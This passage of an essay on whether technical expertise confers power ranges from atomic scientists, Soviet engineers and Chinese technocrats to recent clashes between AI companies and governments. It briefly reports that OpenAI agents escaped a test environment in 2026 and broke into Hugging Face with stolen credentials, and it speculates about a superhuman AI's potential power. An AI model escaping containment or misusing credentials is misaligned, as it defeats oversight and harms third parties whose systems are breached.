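| Heads of large companies | 7.2 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

Engineers did as well as the heads of large companies on the cognitive test as a whole and better on its technical part. But they scored 1.5 points lower in the interview, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When Adams and colleagues worked out which traits best predicted who would become a chief executive, the interview had a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent.

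The median chief executive of a large company outscored 83 percent of men on the cognitive test, and fewer than a fifth of these chief executives were in the top 5 percent. Even on the best combination of all three traits, more than 60,000 men outscored the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of those men worked in corporate management, more than 100 for every large-company chief executive, so a lack of interest in business cannot fully explain why so few of them ran large companies. Some people reached the top by inheritance. Heirs who ran their family's firm averaged only 5.7 on the cognitive test and 5.9 in the interview.

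Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues used the same military tests in "Who Becomes a Politician?" (2017), which covers all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament over several elections. Elected councillors scored higher than the average man and higher than candidates who lost, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. Members of parliament averaged roughly 6.4 on the cognitive test, well above average but below doctors. Politicians also outscored their own brothers, so family background does not explain the pattern. The interview score also predicted success, as it did for chief executives.

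These studies exclude women, whom the army did not test. About 4 percent of men receive the top score of 9, so the score cannot distinguish a good engineer from the best mathematician in Sweden.

Studies differ on whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, followed 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. But Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found that ability rose faster towards the top in similar Finnish records, and could not explain the difference. Even in Finland, the average man in the top 1 percent of earners was only at the 80th percentile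 for cognitive ability.

### Why leaders are rarely the ablest people

Even if ability helps people gain power, the most powerful people can be above average in ability without being the most able. Suppose that ability and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. (This number is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation.) People who are a given number of standard deviations above average in one will then be, on average, 0.3 times that number above average in the other.

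About 1 person in 32,000 is at least four standard deviations above average in power. People at exactly that level would average 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average in ability, which is higher than 88 percent of people but not exceptional. Likewise, people four standard deviations above average in ability would average only 1.2 standard deviations above average in power.

Individuals vary a lot around these averages. The very powerful person has about a 1 in 600 chance of also being four standard deviations above average in ability, which is about 50 times the chance for a random person. But in a country of 10 million adults, only about 320 people would reach that level of power, and about 320 would reach that level of ability. The expected number reaching both is about 0.7, so there is an even chance that nobody would. Patel's observation that the most powerful people are not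 the cleverest is therefore compatible with ability being a real advantage.

The same calculation is little help in predicting the power of an AI with abilities beyond the human range. Putting 20 standard deviations of ability into the formula gives 6 standard deviations of power, enough to be among the eight or so most powerful people in the world. But no human is close to 20 standard deviations above average, so we have no data on whether the relationship stays linear that far out.

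### Individual and national test scores

The economist Garett Jones thinks test scores matter much more for countries than for individuals. He writes in *Hive Mind* that countries in the top tenth for average scores are about eight times as rich per person as those in the bottom tenth. Within a country, the link between scores and pay is moderate. In a review of the book, Thompson (2016) says people with high scores earn about 60 percent more than the national average.

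Jones's main explanation is that people benefit from having skilled neighbours. In his account, groups with high scores save more, cooperate more and support better economic policies. They are also better at work in which one mistake ruins the product. For example, if making a computer chip takes ten workers who each do their part correctly 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of the chips will work. If one worker improves to 99 percent, the figure rises only to 62 percent, but if all ten do, it rises to 90 percent.

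Jones also describes two negotiation experiments at Vanderbilt University that help to separate power-to from power-over. In the first, students haggled over the price of tin, so one side's gain was the other's loss. Students with higher scores on a business school entrance test did no better. In the second, students negotiated a complicated contract between a mall developer and a department store, and getting the details right could benefit both sides. Pairs with higher average scores created more value.

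The national comparison is open to serious doubt. Jones builds on a study by the economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, who think that comparing countries overstates the effect of test scores on growth. Wealth may also raise scores, through better food, health and schools. Bayesian Investor's *Hive Mind* (2016), another review, notes that Hong Kong and Taiwan already had high scores in the 1960s, before they became rich, which is some evidence that high scores lead to wealth.

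National IQ data are worse than data from international school tests. Jones's statistical work used a database that the psychologists Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* reports that the samples for some countries included too many children and rural people, and that a 2010 study could not reproduce the low estimates for Africa. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, considers the database worthless and has persuaded two journals to retract papers that used it. Jones may still be right that skills benefit a whole society more than the people who have them, but we cannot tell from his figures by how much.

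### The atomic scientists, 1939–1946

The physicists who developed the atomic bomb had one of the most important technical leads in history. They could persuade the American government to build the bomb, but they had very little say in how the government used it.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Six years later, he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start work on a bomb before Germany built one. By spring 1945 Germany was losing the war, and Szilard wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman.

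In June, Szilard and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory, under the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of other countries. It warned that a surprise attack would destroy trust and start an arms race, and that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. This forecast was accurate, as the American nuclear monopoly ended about four years later. Military censors altered some of the report's sentences and blotted out another.

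The government had already appointed four other physicists to advise it: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Five days after the Franck Report, they replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that the bomb raised. When experts disagree, officials can follow the advice they prefer.

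Szilard then wrote a petition, dated July 17, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first learned the terms of peace and refused to surrender. Seventy other scientists in Chicago signed it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, prevented the petition from reaching the president. Most of the project's workers could not sign because they did not know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, military authorities stopped people from circulating the petition. At Los Alamos, in New Mexico, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

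Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to the secretary of war until August, and an assistant in the secretary's office filed it as secret. Neither the secretary nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

The scientists never got the chance to persuade Truman with their petition, because Groves controlled their channel to him, as well as their jobs and what they could tell one another. Truman might well have ignored the petition anyway, since most of his advisers favoured using the bomb. After the war, few of the signers continued in weapons work, because many could not get security clearance and others refused on moral grounds.

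The scientists had much more political success once Hiroshima had made the bomb public. In October 1945, Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted and which could have left the army in charge of nuclear research. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence accepted it, but most other scientists did not. They formed a federation, wrote to newspapers and visited members of Congress. Some talked of breaking the army's secrecy rules to force a confrontation, according to TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE*. Even Fermi warned that scientists could not work for the government unless research was free.

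Truman withdrew his support for the bill and in August 1946 signed a different one, which put nuclear research and production under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. This was a real but partial victory over the army. The museum's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) recounts how Groves persuaded a senator to add a committee of military representatives, who could advise but had no final authority. Congress also added strict security rules. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the commission kept nearly all the country's nuclear weapons under Truman, but that the armed forces took over most of them starting under Eisenhower.

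The scientists' success depended on allies. Many members of Congress also distrusted military control, and the government needed physicists to keep working for it in peacetime, when they could take university jobs instead. But the law gave authority to presidential appointees, and only one of the first five commissioners was a scientist.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet test, the committee unanimously advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Teller and Lawrence lobbied for the programme, and Truman ordered it in January 1950.

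In December 1953, the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance because of his past links with communists and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in spring 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because he had not shown enough enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission then upheld the decision four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

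The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) records scientists' loud protests, but these did not change the decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance. Although he knew as much physics as before, he lost his access to secrets and with it his influence over nuclear policy, because both had always depended on the government's permission. The government cancelled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

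### Engineers under Stalin

American officials ended Oppenheimer's career as an adviser, but they did not imprison him. Soviet engineers faced a government with much greater power over them.

*The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (1993), by the historian Loren Graham, is about Peter Palchinsky, a mining engineer who advised the Soviet government on industry in the 1920s, although he had opposed the Bolsheviks in 1917. He thought planners should compare several designs before building anything, choose smaller projects where they made more sense, and give workers decent housing. He criticised the giant dam on the Dnieper and the steel city of Magnitogorsk on these grounds. He also wanted engineers to have a larger part in planning the economy. The secret police arrested him in 1928, and the government had him shot the next year without a public trial.

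In late 1930, prosecutors put eight leading engineers and economic officials on trial. They accused the men of leading a secret "Industrial Party" of some 2,000 members that planned to sabotage industry and seize power with French help, and they named Palchinsky, by then dead, as one of its founders. The party did not exist, and the case rested on confessions. The court sentenced five of the men to death, but the government commuted the sentences to prison terms. The main defendant, Leonid Ramzin, continued his research on boilers as a prisoner and received a Stalin Prize for it in 1943.

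The Soviet Union badly needed engineers at the time because it was building hundreds of factories. This need gave engineers as a group some protection, though it did not save Palchinsky. In 1931 Stalin called for better treatment of the older specialists, partly because the arrests were harming production. But the government reduced its dependence on them by sending more than 100,000 workers and party members to college, many of them to study engineering. It could even make engineers work as prisoners. In the late 1930s, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team designed a bomber in a prison run by the secret police.

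Physicists bargained more successfully after the war. In early 1949, Communist philosophers were planning a conference to denounce relativity and quantum mechanics as contrary to Marxism. In a story David Holloway retells in *Stalin and the Bomb*, the head of the atomic project warned that there would be no bomb without these theories. Stalin cancelled the conference and said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." The story may be embellished, but the conference never took place. The physicists won the freedom to use the theories they needed but gained no say over what Stalin did with the bomb.

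### The Technocracy movement

In the United States, engineers were free to organise and campaign, but few tried to take power. The economist Thorstein Veblen had suggested how they might in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He argued that modern industry could not run without its technicians, so a general strike by a very small part of the population could halt it and let engineers take over from the owners. Veblen did not expect this soon, because most engineers were loyal to their employers.

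The idea that engineers should run industry became popular during the Great Depression. In 1932 the Committee on Technocracy, led by Howard Scott and based at Columbia University, argued that machines had made the existing economy unworkable. It wanted engineers to run industry across North America, and it wanted to replace money with certificates based on the energy used to make goods. With about a quarter of American workers unemployed, newspapers wrote about Technocracy constantly for several months.

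The committee collapsed in January 1933. Reporters had found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering qualifications, his rambling speech on national radio went badly, and Columbia ended its connection with the group. Scott then founded a new organisation, whose members wore grey suits and drove grey cars. It attracted many followers in California and western Canada, but it did not run for office because it expected the economy to collapse and people to turn to the technocrats.

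The historian William Akin argues in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977) that the technocracy movement failed mainly because it had no workable plan for gaining power. The personal failings of its leader, Howard Scott, clearly did some of the damage. But even a better leader could not have made factory owners or Congress step aside, because most working engineers did not support the movement and could have lost their jobs by striking. Franklin Roosevelt hired many experts after he took office in March 1933, but he kept authority over them.

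Roosevelt had defeated Herbert Hoover, an engineer. Hoover had made a fortune in mining, but he became famous for organising food relief in Europe during and after the First World War. He then spent seven years as secretary of commerce before winning the presidency in 1928. His career shows that an engineer could become president of the United States, but also that he needed years of public work as well as engineering to get there.

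### Engineers who ruled China and the Soviet Union

China is the best example of a country where technically trained people held power. The political scientist Cheng Li found that technocrats, meaning officials with a technical education and career, rose from 2 percent of China's ministers in 1982 to 70 percent in 1997. In 2002 the Communist Party appointed nine men to the Politburo Standing Committee, its highest decision-making body. Eight had trained as engineers, and the ninth, Wen Jiabao, was a geologist.

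The late Soviet leadership was similar. Mikhail Gorbachev had studied law, but eight of the Politburo's 12 full members in March 1986 had degrees from engineering, mining or metallurgical institutes.

Part of the explanation is that Communist universities concentrated on engineering. But if about 40 percent of Chinese graduates of that generation were engineers, eight graduates chosen at random would all be engineers less than once in 1,000 tries. So a technical education, or something that went with it, must have helped. One such thing was connections, since four of the nine men had attended Tsinghua University in Beijing.

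These leaders' careers suggest that they owed their rise more to the party than to their technical skill. Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 to 2012, studied hydraulic engineering at Tsinghua, joined the party as a student and worked on dams in the poor province of Gansu. A senior leader in Gansu recommended him in the early 1980s, when the party was replacing elderly revolutionaries with younger, better-educated officials. Hu then ran the party's youth league and its organisations in Guizhou and Tibet, where he oversaw martial law in 1989. Leonid Brezhnev had an even shorter engineering career. He graduated in 1935 and had moved into local government by 1937, when Stalin's purges were creating vacancies.

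Better engineers who disagreed with the Chinese Communist Party did not rise. Huang Wanli, a professor of hydraulic engineering at Tsinghua, warned in 1957 that silt would ruin a huge dam planned for Sanmenxia on the Yellow River. The party labelled him a rightist that year and later sent him to do manual labour. The dam began operating in 1960, and within two years so much silt had built up behind it that engineers had to plan to rebuild it. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, vice-president of a leading science university, called for democracy in the 1980s. The party expelled him in 1987, and after the Tiananmen Square massacre he spent a year hiding in the American embassy before leaving the country.

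Statistical studies also find that education helped people rise, but not always by itself. Andrew Walder, Bobai Li and Donald Treiman found two routes into the elite in a 1996 survey of Chinese careers. People could become professionals with a college degree alone, but to become officials with real authority they usually needed party membership too. In a 2012 study of the party's Central Committee, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found that education and ties to top leaders helped members advance, while presiding over fast economic growth did not. A degree is only a rough measure of technical skill, and if the party had been promoting people for solving practical problems, presiding over growth would probably have helped them too.

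The engineers' dominance did not last. Only two of the seven members of the Standing Committee appointed in 2012 had engineering degrees, even though technology was becoming more important to China. The party had chosen engineers when it wanted them and could later choose others.

Scientists who have led democracies also rose through parties. Margaret Thatcher worked as a research chemist for only a few years before she became a lawyer and then a member of parliament. Angela Merkel was a quantum chemist until she was 35, then spent 15 years in politics and outmanoeuvred several more experienced rivals before she became German chancellor.

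### When experts stop working

In most of these cases, the experts could have exerted the most pressure by stopping work, since other people controlled the budgets, the appointments and the police. Weber's example of slaves suggests that a refusal works only if enough experts join in and nobody can quickly replace or coerce them. The Chicago physicists could not have delayed the bomb in July 1945 by resigning, because Los Alamos had nearly finished it and the scientists there were not going to join them.

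In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for better pay and shorter hours, although the law barred federal employees from striking. Their union thought the government could not keep planes flying without them. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000, ending their careers. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept most flights running. Training replacements took years and was expensive, but the government could afford it.

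Doctors in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan did better in July 1962, when most of them closed their practices for 23 days to stop the government from introducing public health insurance. They had their own savings and a strong professional association, and the government could not arrest them or replace them all, though it brought in some doctors from Britain. In the settlement, the doctors kept the right to charge a fee for each service and to practise outside the public scheme. But the government had won an election promising public insurance and kept it, and within ten years every other province had adopted public insurance too.

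## AI and technology companies facing governments

The air traffic controllers lost because the government could replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff also threatened to walk out, and within five days they had reversed a decision by the board that legally controlled the company. This was one of several recent disputes between people with a technical lead and people with authority. These disputes are a small and unrepresentative sample, because journalists rarely write about engineers who quietly obey. Some are also unresolved. None of the companies tried to overturn a government's authority. They sued, lobbied, funded candidates or refused to supply something, so the disputes are weak evidence about an actor willing to break the law.

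### Two disputes inside OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors. One of the directors was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the most influential researchers in the field. In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. On November 17, Sutskever and three other directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

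The board had the legal authority, but OpenAI could not operate without its staff or without Microsoft, which supplied its computers and had promised it about $13 billion. On November 20, Microsoft offered Altman a new AI laboratory to run. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the removal. Altman had his job back by November 22. Sutskever and two of the directors who had sided with him left the board. Sutskever left the company in May 2024.

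Sutskever had more technical skill than Altman and a share of the board's authority, but he still lost. The employees' skill did matter, because nobody could have replaced 700 of them quickly. Almost all of them joined in, and unlike the Chicago physicists, they had another employer waiting. But they used this strength on behalf of a manager, partly out of loyalty and partly for money. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman.

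Three OpenAI researchers had much less protection in 2026. That July, a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

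Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI says an investigation found the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denies firing them for raising safety concerns. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three say in a letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI has not said what information it means, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

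Whatever the reason, the researchers' expertise did not save their jobs. OpenAI could do without three people, and it could end their access to its systems as easily as the government had ended Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Their letter also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups, including METR, in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". OpenAI can still remove confidential information from the groups' reports and ask them to delay publication. The agreements gave the researchers part of what they wanted, but OpenAI might have made them anyway.

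### Starlink in Ukraine

A state can depend on a supplier as heavily as OpenAI depended on its staff. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help. Musk's company SpaceX owned Starlink, a satellite internet service with no real competitor. The first Starlink terminals reached Ukraine within days, and the army was soon using the service to direct artillery and fly drones.

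In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive boats, steered through SpaceX's Starlink network, to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. SpaceX had not switched on the service there, and Musk refused an urgent request to do so. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk later said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian offensive near Kherson in September 2022, but SpaceX disputed the report.

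In the Sevastopol case, Elon Musk, a businessman with no public office, stopped a military operation by a state at war. It is the clearest recent example of a technical lead giving someone power because others depend on the technology. But his power, like that of Frederick the Great's officials, was mostly the power to obstruct. In October 2022 he proposed a peace plan that would have given Crimea to Russia, and Ukraine's government rejected it.

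Even the veto did not last, as Ukrainian boats damaged Russian ships at Sevastopol before the end of October 2022. When news leaked that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of the service, Musk promised to keep paying. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract that gave the US government more say over Starlink's use in Ukraine. SpaceX also has reason to listen to the US government, which is one of its largest customers and licenses its launches.

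### The Department of Government Efficiency

Musk had far more access to the state in 2025, when President Donald Trump lent him authority. Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, the day he took office. It was a renamed White House technology office rather than a true department, which only Congress can create. Musk, who had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, led it in practice and recruited young engineers, some from his own companies.

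Within weeks, DOGE staff had access to the Treasury system that makes most federal payments and to the government's personnel records. In June the Supreme Court let them use Social Security data as well. Their skills helped them search these systems quickly, but they got in because of Trump's mandate. Equally skilled engineers without the president's support would have been committing a crime. When two security officials at USAID, the foreign aid agency, refused to let DOGE staff into restricted areas, the administration put both on leave.

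DOGE made some changes that are hard to reverse. It helped to close USAID, and about 154,000 federal employees accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. But it fell far short of its main aim, which was to cut federal spending. Musk had talked of cutting $2 trillion, while DOGE eventually claimed savings of $214 billion, and reporters found large errors in its lists, such as an $8 million contract recorded as $8 billion. Total federal spending rose that year because most of it goes to pensions, health care, defence and interest. Engineers cannot cut these by finding waste in a database, and changing those programmes requires Congress.

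In March 2025 Trump told his cabinet that its members, not Musk, were in charge of their departments' cuts. Musk left the government at the end of May and then attacked Trump's budget bill. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Congress passed the bill. In November, eight months before DOGE was due to end, the head of the federal personnel office said that it no longer existed as a central body.

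### Anthropic and the Pentagon

DOGE's engineers did what the president wanted, but Anthropic tried to stop the military from putting its model to two uses, and both sides suffered for it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

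The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

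These bans existed only in the contract. Once it had delivered a model, Anthropic could not see how the department used it, change it, or shut it down. It therefore had much less power over the military than SpaceX, which can switch off a terminal during a battle.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs for national security. Lin points out that using the act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the label would treat it as a danger.

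Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. According to Lawfare, the government was not known to have done this to an American company before, and had publicly used such powers only once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

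Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results:

- **California.** Lin blocked the government's measures in March. On August 27 she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She struck down one of the two designations, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.
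- **Washington.** The federal appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models could shut down and make military operations fail. It also rejected the claim of retaliation.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its information systems, including through its contractors, but under Lin's ruling it cannot stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors"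 (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse thought it would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions and ended up removing it. Anthropic wanted to keep both the contract and its two bans, but it lost the contract. It could still set the terms for selling its own product, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying AI from others on different terms.

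Anthropic's technical advantage gave it some bargaining power. On March 4, the day the formal notice arrived, a Pentagon official was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Senior White House officials soon met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started using the model.

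But the lead alone would probably not have protected Anthropic, whose best defence against the executive branch was the authority of the courts. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's measures, and it told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. Hegseth's order, read literally, would also have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which it relies on for computing power and sales, because all three have military contracts. Anthropic went on to have a very successful year, in part because a judge suspended the order within a month and officials mostly obeyed her.

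Other parts of the government have used more ordinary powers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents". Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models, Axios reported in "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe".

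The commission has not announced any findings, so it is too early to say who will get what they want. Subpoenas address the problem Weber described, in which experts keep their political masters ignorant. A regulator can demand a developer's records without understanding the model as well as the developer does, but it needs staff who can make sense of them.

### Nvidia and the export controls

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, has had more success in changing American policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that fell just within the limits. A year later the government tightened the limits to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed another one, the H20, which complied until officials changed the rules again.

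The Trump administration restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and other obligations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. He argued that a ban would help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and that the United States would gain more by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In July, days after the two men met, the government said it would allow sales again. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

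Lobbying may only partly explain Nvidia's apparent win against a national security policy. Some of Trump's advisers already agreed with Huang, and the United States was negotiating with China over rare earth minerals, which American factories needed. The win was also limited, since Nvidia did not get permission to sell its best chips.

Nvidia had the better product, but to sell it in China it needed the consent of the Chinese government as well as the American one. China's government discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly because it wanted them to use Chinese chips. In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

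### State AI laws

AI companies have been better at weakening laws than at preventing them. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, which Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million.

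Many companies would prefer a single national law that overrides the states' laws, but have so far failed to get one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from the budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them.

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He then ran for the state Senate, criticised the AI industry's political spending during his campaign, and won.

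### The 2026 midterm elections

Two networks raised large sums to influence the congressional elections of November 2026, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation of AI and a national law that overrides state ones. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

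The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website says that both support some guardrails, such as protecting children online, and that they differ most over whether federal law should override state laws.

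Leading the Future copied its approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish critics. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Three of the races show how mixed the results were:

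| Race | Spending by AI super PACs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Republican primary for a House seat in Texas, March | About $372,000 for Chris Gober | Gober won |
| Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, June | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores and about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Senate election in South Carolina, November | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |

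Voters may not have known that the AI industry was helping Gober. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI.

Bores was a more important target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat him, and he lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat still went to someone who wanted to regulate the industry.

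By the autumn, AI money had become a liability. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". On election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records in late October and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

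Election results are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Most of the Republicans the two networks supported in close races lost, but many would probably have lost anyway because Democrats did well across the country. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where its candidates would have won without help. It may have been paying for the goodwill of future members of Congress, which will only show up in their votes. The campaign against Bores may also have made other legislators more cautious, even though his successor in the race held similar views.

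The elections left Congress more inclined to regulate AI, the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects rules to keep differing between states but thinks that a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill would still have to survive a veto by Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation. For now, Trump's veto power is the industry's main protection from strict federal laws, and his term ends in January 2029.

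## Experiments on whether AI's technical skill extends to social skill

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. The super PACs that the AI industry funded in 2026 nonetheless spent much of their money on ordinary advertisements.

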